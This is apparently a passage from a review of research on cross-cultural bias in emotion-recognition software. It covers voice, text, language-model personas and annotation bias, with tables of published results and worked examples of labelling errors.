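*s*ₑ = *a*ₑ + Σⱼ (*g*ₑⱼ + *c*ₑⱼ + *x*ₑⱼ + *p*ₑⱼ) *z*ⱼ,

where *z*ⱼ is the recording's value on measure *j* and *a*ₑ allows for how common the emotion is. The weight *g* is the same for everyone, while *c*, *x* and *p* are adjustments for the speaker's culture, sex and individual style. If loudness has a large *g* for anger, people everywhere tend to get louder when they express it. If it has a large *p* for one man, his loudness when angry differs from what his culture and sex would suggest. Neutral speech always scores zero, and the model chooses the answer with the highest score.

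The shared weights accounted for only 20% to 25% of the model's predictions. Individual style contributed most for every emotion except surprise, and culture usually came second. With only the shared weights, the model correctly labelled 40.8% of the recordings, averaged over the seven answers. Adding culture raised this to 48.6%, and adding sex and individual style raised it to 69.8%.

These percentages overstate how well a system would do with new callers, because the researchers calculated them on the same recordings they used to train the model. In a separate test on new speakers, the model scored 22.7% and a more conventional classifier scored 25.5%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. People do much better with foreign voices in listening tests, so the seven measures evidently leave out much of what people hear.

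The estimate for culture is also uncertain because most collections of recordings came from a single country and language. An adjustment for Dutch speakers, for example, may partly reflect the microphone or the director's instructions. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found that the acoustic patterns of the same emotion were fairly consistent within a collection but very different across collections.

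### Training in one language and testing in another

Developers adapt large speech models, called foundation models, for emotion recognition. One, WavLM, learned from 94,000 hours of speech without emotion labels. Developers can train such a model further on labelled recordings, or train only a small classifier that uses its output.

Labelled recordings of natural speech exist in few languages. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 35 collections in 15 languages and classified 28 as acted. The seven "in-the-wild" collections are in English, Mandarin or Urdu, and one of the English ones consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. The largest English collection has 324 hours of podcasts, while the Urdu one has 400 clips totalling about 20 minutes. For most of the acted collections, the reference label is the emotion the actor was trying to express.

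Geng and colleagues tested how well systems trained on such recordings work in another language. They trained one model on Chinese recordings and another on German ones. Six native speakers of each language did the same task with a smaller set of clips. Both the models and the listeners chose between angry, happy, neutral and sad, so guessing would score 25%.

| Listener or model | Chinese recordings | German recordings |
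|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Model trained on Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| Model trained on German | 52.2% | 98.9% |

Each model was more accurate than native listeners in the language it was trained on, but less accurate than foreign listeners in the other language. More elaborate training raised the two cross-language scores to at most 70.7% and 58.5%. The German-trained model often failed to recognise neutral and sad Chinese speech, and the Chinese-trained model often labelled happy German speech as neutral, as the Chinese listeners did.

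The score of 98.9% is weak evidence about German speakers in general, because the model was trained and tested on the same actor's voice. The drop to 52.2% therefore coincides with changes in both language and speakers, from one man to ten men and women. The German listeners did slightly better than the Chinese listeners on the Chinese recordings, the opposite of an in-group advantage, but six people per group are too few to support a firm conclusion.

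An older test has similar problems. Kanwal, Asghar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the evidence of speech emotional dialects using artificial intelligence*, trained a simpler classifier on each of six acted collections and tested it on all six. Every version did best on its own collection. The researchers describe the results as accuracy rates, but they look like shares of a total. The figures for the German-trained version are 28%, 17%, 16%, 15%, 14% and 10%, which add up to exactly 100%, as do the figures for the British-trained version. The four British speakers were all men and the two Canadian speakers were both women, so the supposed cultural difference between them could be a difference between the sexes.

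A fairer comparison uses natural speech from many people. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained WavLM on 104 hours of English podcasts and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts and other recordings. Annotators had labelled both podcast collections using the same procedure, rating arousal, valence and dominance on scales from 1 to 7.

The loss from crossing languages was much smaller here. In preliminary tests, the English model's correlations with Taiwanese annotators' ratings were about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than those of a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin. After two hours of additional training on Mandarin, the English model predicted arousal about as well as the Mandarin model. It needed 20 hours to match that model on valence.

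This fits the view that valence depends more on words than arousal does. But the Mandarin model also predicted valence poorly, with a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for arousal. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect this is because WavLM had learned mostly from English speech, which would give even the Mandarin model an English bias.

Comparing the two sets of results suggests that some of the large losses in tests with acted speech come from changes in speakers, scripts and recording conditions rather than language. The tasks also differ. Predicting a degree of arousal transfers more easily across languages than telling anger from happiness, which both raise the pitch of the voice.

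### Differences within a language

People who speak the same language can also sound different, but there is less evidence on how this affects emotion-recognition systems. Geng and colleagues report their models' accuracy by language but not by the speaker's sex or accent, and so do Halmai and Gosztolya. Elobaid found larger demographic gaps for audio, but those tests did not include emotion recognition.

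The pitch difference between men and women is larger than the average rise from neutral to angry speech, and sex contributed to the predictions in van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's model. A system trained on a few men could therefore misjudge emotion in women's voices, or the reverse. Foundation models are trained on many voices of both sexes, which may reduce the problem, but they still learn what anger sounds like from the labelled recordings.

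Emotion may also be harder to recognize in people speaking a second language. A Mandarin speaker may carry the rhythm and melody of Mandarin into English, and a system trained on English may mistake this accent for emotion. The speaker may also feel less when speaking English, as some bilingual people report, in which case a lower emotion score would be correct. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need recordings of the same people in both languages, along with the speakers' reports of how they felt.

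Speakers of a minority dialect don't always recognise emotion best in that dialect. *Cross-regional cultural recognition of adolescent voice emotion* reports that Chinese adolescents who spoke the Shaoxing dialect recognised emotions better in Mandarin than in their own dialect or in English. They may have learned more about emotional speech from Mandarin at school and on television than from the dialect at home, or the Mandarin recordings may have been clearer. If the first explanation is right, hiring annotators who speak a dialect would not guarantee accurate emotion labels for it.

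### Does the software listen to the tone?

Large language models that accept audio can name a speaker's emotion without special training, but they may do so mainly from the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on recordings in which the words were neutral, matched the tone or conflicted with it, and on wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score.

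| Type of recording | Recording only | Recording and transcript | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words match tone | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Words conflict with tone | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | | 32.6% |

Gemini made some use of tone, since it scored well above the simple strategy when the words were neutral. But when words and tone matched, it scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, and using the audio instead did not improve the score. It did worst on laughs and sighs, which contain no words. A transcript could also interfere with a model's use of tone. When the words were neutral, adding a transcript to the audio lowered the score of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 34.0% to 19.8%.

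These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle tone of voice better. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models from the same period and earlier. For *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, they created 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English in which the words and tone conflict. In one, a speaker says "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you" in a perfunctory voice. Twelve people checked the clips and discarded any in which the intended emotion wasn't clear from the tone.

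Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the intended emotion in 34.7% of the clips, compared with 75.4% on a standard collection of acted speech. HuBERT, a foundation model with a classifier added, scored 32.9%, compared with 80.1% on another standard collection. The conflict between words and tone may not explain the whole drop. The clips used artificial voices, and the test had no matching set in which the same voices spoke with words and tone in agreement. Models that relied almost entirely on sound scored only 25% to 30%, though the words should not have misled them.

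Peng and colleagues built a system that analyses sound and words separately, then combines the most prominent parts of each. It scored 59.4% on the conflicting clips. That score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose some of the system's settings that worked best on those same clips. Better handling of sarcasm didn't make the system better at recognising emotion in general. It scored about 20 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-Omni on each of two unfamiliar collections without deliberate conflicts.

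How much a model uses tone also depends on its instructions. Zhang, Chou and colleagues gave two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, five versions of the same request. On one collection, the wording changed Qwen2-Audio's score by 49 points on a 100-point scale. Asking it to describe the sound of the voice first gave the best result on 13 of 18 acted collections in languages other than English, but on only 3 of 10 in English. Asking it to transcribe the words first improved its results on 6 of the 7 in-the-wild collections. The exception was Urdu, possibly because the model's training data included little of it.

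A model that relies on words will misread people whose tone contradicts what they say. If an angry traveller says "No problem, thank you" through clenched teeth, the model may report gratitude. It would miss more anger where people are expected to keep their words polite when angry than where people complain openly, even if both groups sound equally angry.

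## How well does software read emotion in text across cultures?

A typed message has no facial expression or tone of voice, so software must judge emotion from words, punctuation and emoji. Suppose an employee posts, "The boss yelled at the new clerk in front of everyone 😂". The writer expresses amusement, a reader may feel indignant, and the clerk probably felt ashamed or angry. The correct label depends on whose emotion the software is supposed to identify.

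Researchers test all three tasks, and culture can affect the answer to each. A reader from another group may mistake the writer's joke for cruelty, or find the scene less shocking. The clerk may be more likely to feel shame in one country and anger in another. Software that predicts the clerk's feelings well may still be unable to tell a joke from an insult, so its score on one task is weak evidence of how well it does the others.

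### Changing only the name

Early tests of bias changed who a sentence was about. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 short sentences from templates such as "<Person> feels angry" (an example given in the 2020 survey *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*). Within a template, only the emotion word and the words indicating the person's gender or race changed. More than 75% of the 219 systems tested tended to give higher emotion scores to sentences about one gender or race, and racial bias was more common than gender bias. The differences were mostly small, averaging under 3%, but reached 34% in some systems.

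Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) put Asian or Western names, foods and places into the same social media posts in nine Asian languages. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Gemma families differed in which cultures they linked to positive or negative sentiment. Sentiment is coarser than emotion, and swapping names tests only how a system treats the people a text mentions, not how well it understands people who write differently.

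### African American English and false anger

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested that with tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. Not all African Americans use it and some other people do, so the researchers scored each tweet for features of the dialect instead of guessing the writer's race. The features included "be" used to describe a habit ("I be out every Friday"), a missing "is" ("She a nurse"), and certain slang and swear words.

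Twelve annotators, including four of the researchers, labelled 875 tweets, about half of which had high dialect scores. Only the three annotators who were African American and spoke the dialect supplied the reference labels for the high-scoring tweets. All twelve shared the work on the rest. The researchers then calculated each model's false positive rate for anger.

| Model | Average false positive rate for anger | Rate on dialect tweets divided by rate on other tweets |
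|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |

SpanEmo, a classifier that social scientists often use, wrongly found anger in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. These rates are probably so high because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05. GPT-4o mini made fewer mistakes, but the relative gap between the two groups of tweets was larger. It also missed joy four times as often in dialect tweets as in the others. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini further trained on community histories and folk tales, did only slightly better on anger.

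Swear words account for part of the problem. In "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean little more than "him". The use of "ass" in such phrases was more closely associated with the emotion labels given by the models and the nine other annotators than with those given by the dialect speakers. For joy, anger and disgust, the models also agreed more with the other annotators than with the dialect speakers. The models would therefore have looked more accurate if the reference labels had come from people who didn't speak the dialect.

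Unlike the FairFace audit, this study reports false positive rates, so a difference in how often each group wrote angry tweets wouldn't by itself explain the gap. The dialect speakers found more anger than the other annotators did, so they weren't reluctant to see it. They also agreed with one another about anger more than the others did, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

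But three people can't represent everyone who uses the dialect. Each dialect tweet also had only one or two annotators, while the other tweets had 3.4 on average. Some of the measured gap could come from these differences in labelling. The tweets are also old and come from one county.

Dorn and colleagues also ran most of the models on 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. Predicted anger tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (correlation of 0.27) and lower in those with more white residents (−0.51). Nobody had labelled these tweets, so some of the pattern could reflect real differences in what people wrote. A researcher using such scores to map well-being across the city would still risk mistaking dialect for anger.

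### English patterns in other languages

Many systems for languages other than English start from a multilingual model, which learns from text in many languages. The model represents each word or sentence as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and places similar meanings close together. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues asked whether such a model arranges emotion words in other languages the same way it arranges English ones.

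They compared sentences such as "I feel joy" for 271 emotions. The numbers in two models' embeddings aren't directly comparable, but the distances within each model are. Let *a*ₑ be the embedding of emotion *e* in one model or language, and *b*ₑ its embedding in another. The similarity for *e* is the correlation, across all the other emotions *j*, between

‖*a*ₑ − *a*ⱼ‖ and ‖*b*ₑ − *b*ⱼ‖.

If joy is close to pride and far from grief in both, the correlation will tend to be high. The table shows the average similarity to English.

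| Language | Separate model for each language | One multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Emotion words in the other three languages formed a pattern much closer to the English one in the multilingual model than in the single-language models. The English pattern changed less between the two kinds of model, with a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the other languages.

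Different teams had trained the separate models on different kinds of text, which may also explain some of the low similarity between them. The list of emotions was originally in English, so the test left out emotion words with no English equivalent, which an English pattern is likely to fit worst. Machine translation also reduced the list's 271 entries to 210 distinct Chinese ones.

The same team then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations, such as when guests keep their shoes on indoors. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated how closely the answers matched what a native speaker would say. The English answers were rated highest. For Chinese and Japanese, answers to an English question that began "You live in China" or "You live in Japan" were rated higher than answers to the same question asked in Chinese or Japanese.

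In one example, when asked in English how someone in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered "nervous and anxious". When asked in Japanese, it answered "fun and exciting". The Japanese word for "confronting" can also mean facing off in a contest, so translation may have caused that mistake. The study had few volunteers, so it is better evidence that such mismatches occur than of how common they are.

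### Labels from local speakers

Researchers have often made emotion data for languages other than English by translating labelled English texts. Two projects from 2025 used speakers of each language instead. For *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), fluent speakers labelled nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, including Hausa, Tatar and Emakhuwa. Annotators could choose more than one of six emotions for each text, and they rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity was above 0.5.

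The labels record what most people think the writer might have felt. This can differ greatly from the writer's own account, as it did in the American study of 729 posts. Muhammad and colleagues found that language models did worse in languages with little training data. The highest score for Yoruba was 27.44 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The models they prompted, including Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

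The texts differ too much from language to language for the scores to show which culture's emotions are hardest to read. The Yoruba texts are news, the Afrikaans ones are speeches and the Algerian Arabic ones come from a translated novel. Some of the Hindi and Marathi sentences came from ChatGPT. The project also excluded texts with a lot of swearing, so it would probably miss many of the errors that Dorn and colleagues found.

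Each of these texts is in only one language, so they can't show whether people in different cultures would react differently to the same event. To make that comparison, *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when…?" At least five people in each of six countries (Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) answered each question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The questions pose the third task, predicting what a person in a described situation would feel.

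Germany and India had the same most common answer on only 29% of the questions, and even the pairs of countries that agreed most matched on 55%. For example, most respondents in the United States, Mexico, India and Ethiopia said they would feel guilty about failing to tip a waiter, while those in Germany and the Emirates were neutral. GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries.

When the question was in English and named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority answer 64% of the time for Mexico, 60% for the United States and 40% for India. Ministral 8B had the highest score, 72% for Germany when prompted in German, but this result needs some caution. German respondents often chose "neutral", so a model that tended to give that answer would score well even if it had learned little about Germany.

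### Situations that divide cultures

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, using only situations that seem likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. The researchers began with about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how the main character feels. Three language models predicted the answers in seven languages, and the researchers discarded stories whose predicted emotion was the same in every language. They then picked the stories with the largest predicted differences, and at least five native speakers per language chose the reference label from 14 emotions.

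The researchers tested 17 models on 1,166 text-only stories in each language. The table gives the accuracy of three of the better-known models. Random guessing would score 7%.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 54% | 62% |
| Spanish | 53% | 45% | 34% |
| Arabic | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Hindi | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Swahili | 46% | 50% | 38% |
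| Chinese | 43% | 40% | 48% |
| Japanese | 36% | 43% | 30% |

All three models did best in English, but the order of the other languages differed by model. Models tended to predict agitated emotions too often and quiet ones too rarely, including contentment, which some cultures value more than others. For Japanese stories, the share of model answers naming sadness or embarrassment was typically about 20 percentage points lower than the share among native speakers. Such a model might label the scolded clerk angry when most Japanese readers would expect embarrassment.

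These scores don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary messages, because Dai and colleagues deliberately removed the stories on which cultures seemed to agree. They used models to choose which stories to show native speakers, so the test leaves out any story for which the models wrongly predicted that all seven groups would feel the same. Two of the three models that did the filtering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among those tested.

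### Feelings about art in three cultures

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied what viewers themselves feel, collecting reactions to 6,792 artworks, 44% of them non-Western, from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Each viewer chose one of nine answers, such as awe, sadness or amusement, and wrote a short explanation. The most common emotion in each language group became that group's reference label for the artwork. All three groups had the same label for only 14% of the artworks, and each had a different label for 20%.

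The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are much newer than the models in most other tests of this kind, but they already have successors. The first row of the table shows how often individual viewers agreed with their own group's label, a rough guide to how well a person could do.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who chose their group's label | 71% | 76% | 70% |
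| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 51% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 42% | 32% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because each viewer's own vote helped decide the label, but the models still come much closer to them for English speakers than for Arabic speakers. Arabic-speaking viewers agreed with one another about as much as English-speaking viewers did, so the Arabic labels aren't simply too inconsistent to predict. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, also improved from 38% to 62% on Arabic after training on part of the data.

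The test has a selection effect because Chen and colleagues kept an artwork only if each group clearly favoured one emotion, which excluded many works that divided viewers within a culture. Language is also a rough measure of culture. For the newly collected works, about three-quarters of the Arabic-speaking viewers lived in Egypt, and their reactions may not match those of viewers in Morocco or Iraq.

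### The language of the prompt

Tests since 2023 have mostly found that models understand a culture's emotions no better when prompted in the local language, such as Japanese for Japanese feelings, than when prompted in English, and sometimes much worse. The table compares English and local-language prompts for the same questions or pictures.

| Test | Model | Culture | English prompt | Local-language prompt |
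|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CULEMO* | GPT-4 | Ethiopia | 54% | 29% |
| *CULEMO* | GPT-4 | United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% |
| *CULEMO* | GPT-4 | India | 40% | 40% |
| *CULEMO* | GPT-4 | Mexico | 64% | 65% |
| *Tears or Cheers?*, stories with pictures | Gemma 3 27B | Japanese | 44% | 30% |
| *ArtECulture* | Qwen3.6-27B | Chinese | 50% | 39% |
| *ArtECulture* | Qwen3.6-27B | Arabic | 38% | 38% |

One likely reason is that most models learned from far more text in English than in any other language, and some of that English text is about other countries. This would give them more training in following English instructions, and possibly more information about how people elsewhere feel. Dai and colleagues suggest that a local-language prompt may also bring out stereotypes associated with the language, but they didn't test this.

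Some of the loss may not be cultural. On the questions about the Emirates, Ministral 8B scored 61% in English and 6% in Arabic. Guessing among six answers would score about 17%, so the model probably failed to follow the instructions or gave answers in an unusable form. Counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of each gap comes from such failures.

Prompt language also affects comparisons between cultures. The main *ArtECulture* scores came from prompts in each group's own language, which may have lowered the Chinese results. In the follow-up test, however, Qwen3.6-27B scored highest on English speakers' reactions in all three prompt languages. Switching to English prompts would therefore narrow the gap for Chinese speakers but not close it.

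### Giving a model a nationality

Developers can also tell a model whose feelings to predict by assigning it an identity, or persona, with an instruction such as "You live in India" or "You are a person from Zambia". A persona can help when a question gives no other sign of the country. In the *CULEMO* tests, naming India raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions in Hindi by 21 percentage points. The gain was much smaller in some other languages, such as Spanish, where GPT-4 improved by 1 point.

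Personas had much less effect when a model had to identify what someone else had felt. For *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026), Turdubaeva and Lee used 5,250 descriptions of emotional events that students in 15 countries had written in the 1990s, each labeled by its writer with the emotion they had felt. Six models identified the emotion in every description 15 times, once as a person from each country. This separates the writer's culture from the interpreter's.

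GPT-4o's accuracy depended far more on the writer's country than on the persona's. Its average accuracy ranged from 72% to 75% across personas, but from 62% for events from China to 80% for events from Austria and Malawi. A Chinese persona raised its accuracy on Chinese events to 67%, but across all 15 countries, average accuracy was 74% whether or not the persona matched the writer's country.

The test can't show whether the personas were realistic. The models had to name the emotion the persona would feel, but their answers were scored against the emotion the writer had felt. If a model with a Zambian persona answered "anger" for an event that had made a Chinese student ashamed, the answer could have been right about Zambians and still counted as wrong. The models also read all the events in English, so translation may have made the Chinese ones harder.

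Another test compared personas with people from the same groups. In an earlier survey, 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that connect people to others, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly overall than European Americans did, while European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

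In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the survey to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B, each with American, Mexican and Chilean personas. All six models reproduced the Latin American pattern, but they also gave it to the European American persona, although European Americans had reported the reverse. The error is surprising because English training text contains so much about Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the personas may be too friendly because companies train chatbots to be agreeable.

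The models' answers were also too uniform. The researchers measured variety with the effective number of ratings,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i* on the scale. If people use all six points equally, *N* is 6, and if everyone gives the same rating, it is 1. It averaged 4.94 for the Americans in the survey but 2.79 for the models playing them. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since the researchers asked each model the same question 190 times with the same short description, while the survey respondents differed in age, personality and experience. Making the models' answers more random didn't reliably bring them closer to people's.

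A persona can therefore turn a national average, or a mistaken idea of one, into a prediction about everyone from that country. In the study of events from 15 countries, the models named shame more often when given a Chinese persona. Turdubaeva and Lee connect this to research on the social role of shame in China, but warn that models can reinforce such patterns. They cite earlier work in which models mostly predicted sadness for women and anger for men.

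Nationality is also a poor guide to what one person feels, as the video study by Cowen and colleagues showed. If an airline's software took into account that a customer was Chinese, it might be more likely to label her complaint as embarrassment and less likely to detect her anger.

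## Why do these errors arise, and can they be corrected?

If the airline's software misses a Chinese customer's anger, the airline needs to know why before it can fix the problem. Developers may have trained the software on too few people like her. She may show anger differently from the people in the training data. Annotators may have mislabelled the emotions of people like her. Or she may feel something that none of the software's categories describes. Most audits can't show which of these is the cause, and a fix for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

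| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | A collection has hardly any older East Asian faces | Errors fall when developers add well-labelled examples from the group |
| Different expression of the same feeling | People in one group seldom scowl when angry | Errors persist with plenty of examples, and people's own reports link the same movement to different feelings in different groups |
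| Annotators who misread a group | Annotators see anger in Black children who show another emotion | Labels differ for faces that make the same movement |
| Categories that do not fit | A list offers "anxiety" and "grief" to speakers who use one word for both | Annotators from the group can't settle on any of the options |

Several causes can operate at once. A collection may include few people with dark skin, and annotators may have misread some of those few.

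### One scowl in three groups

This invented example shows the second cause on its own. Three groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who are angry, and a system flags everyone who scowls. In group A, 60% of the angry people scowl, and so do 10% of the others. In group B, the figures are 30% and 10%. In group C, 60% of the angry people scowl, but so do 25% of the others, because people in this group often scowl when they concentrate.

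| Group | Angry people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of angry people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 43% | 70% |
| C | 120 | 200 | 38% | 40% |
| All three | 300 | 360 | 45% | 50% |

The groups are the same size and every label is correct, so a shortage of examples or careless annotation can't explain the differences. A model trained on this mix and given only the scowl learns that a scowling person has a 45% chance of being angry. That is too low for group A and too high for B and C. Adding another million people in the same proportions would only make the 45% estimate more precise. Changing the proportions would change the estimate, but no single figure can be right for all three groups.

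A model that also knew each person's group could learn the correct probability that a scowling person is angry, which is 60% in group A, 43% in group B and 38% in group C. It still couldn't pick out the 140 angry people in group B who don't scowl. Correct probabilities can also lead to odd decisions. If the airline alerted a supervisor whenever the chance of anger exceeded 50%, only scowling members of group A would get help, even though angry people in group C scowl just as often.

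Group C would benefit more from information about the situation. Its members scowl when they concentrate, which causes 120 of its 200 mistaken flags. If the system could detect that those 120 people were filling in a form, and ignored their scowls, 60% of the remaining flags would be right, the same as in group A. The system wouldn't need to know which group anyone belonged to.

The percentages are made up, but real scowls are ambiguous too. Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study of photographs in which professional actors portrayed detailed scenarios. Actors might scowl, frown or laugh to convey anger, and they sometimes scowled to convey concentration. But actors' choices can't show how often each expression occurs in ordinary life.

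### The same movement with a different label

Annotators are a separate source of error, and Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, found a way to look for it. Women's extra "happy" labels could reflect real smiles or annotators' stereotypes. Chen and Joo separated the two by comparing men and women who made the same facial movements. By their definition, happiness labels are unbiased if

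P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, man),

where AU6 is the raised cheek and AU12 the pulled lip corner.

They measured the movements with OpenFace, after first checking that it was equally accurate for men and women. On 24,600 images that experts had already coded, it was right about the raised cheek in 86% of cases for both sexes and about the lip corner in 89%. They then compared the labels in two studio collections and three internet collections (ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet). The internet collections often contained significant gender bias, especially in "happy" and "angry" labels. Models trained on the labels learned the bias, and standard methods for making models fairer didn't fully remove it.

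When most annotators share a stereotype, the errors it causes don't cancel out, however many annotators label each picture. Developers often assume otherwise, treating annotators' mistakes as random noise that cancels out in a large collection.

The test is limited because two action units don't describe a whole face, and a tilted head or a party in the background could reasonably affect a label. The evidence on race is also much weaker than that on gender, because white faces dominate these collections. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, say that Chen and Joo reported no systematic racial bias in the labels and put this down to the imbalance. With so few faces from some groups, a real bias could easily go unnoticed.

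Chen and Joo's remedy uses action units during training as well. The model turns each face into a list of numbers, and an extra penalty, called a triplet loss, applies to faces taken three at a time. For a face *x*, a face *p* with similar action units and a face *n* with different ones, a common form of the penalty is

max(0, ‖*x* − *p*‖² − ‖*x* − *n*‖² + *m*).

The loss falls to zero once *x* is closer to *p* than to *n* by the margin *m*. The model therefore learns to treat people who make similar movements alike, whatever their gender. Chen and Joo report that this removed more annotation bias than existing methods did.

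The remedy suits a system that describes expressions, since a smile should get the same description on anyone's face. It is less suitable for a system that infers feelings, because a scowl has a 60% chance of meaning anger in group A, 43% in group B and 38% in group C. Giving every scowl the same answer would bring back the 45%. Developers therefore have to decide whether a label describes an expression or a feeling before they correct it.

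### What a majority vote discards

Many data sets reduce several annotators' answers to one label. Suppose five annotators look at a photograph of a woman from group C who is concentrating. Four come from group A and choose "angry". The fifth comes from group C and chooses "concentrating". A majority vote labels the photograph "angry", and the finished data set omits the answer of the only annotator who knew the expression.

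One alternative is to train the model on the shares of votes. Let *q*ₖ be the share of annotators who chose answer *k*, and *p*ₖ the probability the model gives it. Training usually tries to minimise

−Σₖ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares, 80% "angry" and 20% "concentrating". With the majority label, *q* is 1 for "angry", so training pushes the model towards certainty.

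Keeping the shares preserves the doubt, but the four outsiders still outvote the insider. If developers also recorded who gave each answer, they could predict how annotators from each group would label a face and decide whose judgement to use. Dorn and colleagues, for example, took the reference labels for dialect tweets only from people who spoke the dialect. Background information also helps to distinguish real differences of interpretation from carelessness. Culture is a likely reason if answers differ by the annotators' group, but not if one annotator gives different answers to the same picture on different days.

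Some datasets have too few labels per image to preserve disagreement between annotators. Fan and colleagues point out that AffectNet's labels came from only 12 annotators and that most images were labelled by just one of them. When two annotators labelled the same subset, they agreed on 51% of neutral faces and 80% of happy ones. RAF-DB had about 40 annotators for each image, so its makers could have published the full spread of labels.

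### Can high accuracy show that the labels are right?

Agreement among annotators is also a poor test of the emotion categories. *Granularity paradox* (2026), which studies how lists of emotions affect GPT-5, cites evidence that annotators agree less when categories are finer and have vaguer boundaries. A developer who wants high agreement will therefore tend to choose a short list, whether or not it suits the people in the recordings.

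The software can only choose from its list of emotions. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. If her expression conveys something that wasn't on the program's list, those percentages couldn't show it.

High accuracy doesn't show that the labels are correct either. Suppose annotators label people in groups A, B and C as angry if and only if they scowl. A system that flags scowls will match those labels perfectly in every group, so an audit against them will find no disparity. But two in five of its flags in group A, and more than three in five in group C, will be for people who weren't angry.

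Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces how Ekman's experiments supplied machine learning with its emotion categories. For the 1969 study, Ekman and colleagues searched 3,000 photographs for those that showed "the pure display of a single affect". Viewers then matched each selected photograph to one of six listed emotions. This design was easy to turn into a task for a computer, with a face as the input and one of a few words as the answer. In 1992 Ekman and computer scientists reported to the US National Science Foundation on automating the measurement of faces, because coding one minute of video by hand took about an hour. The new software could speed up the measurement, but it provided no independent test of whether six was the right number of emotions.

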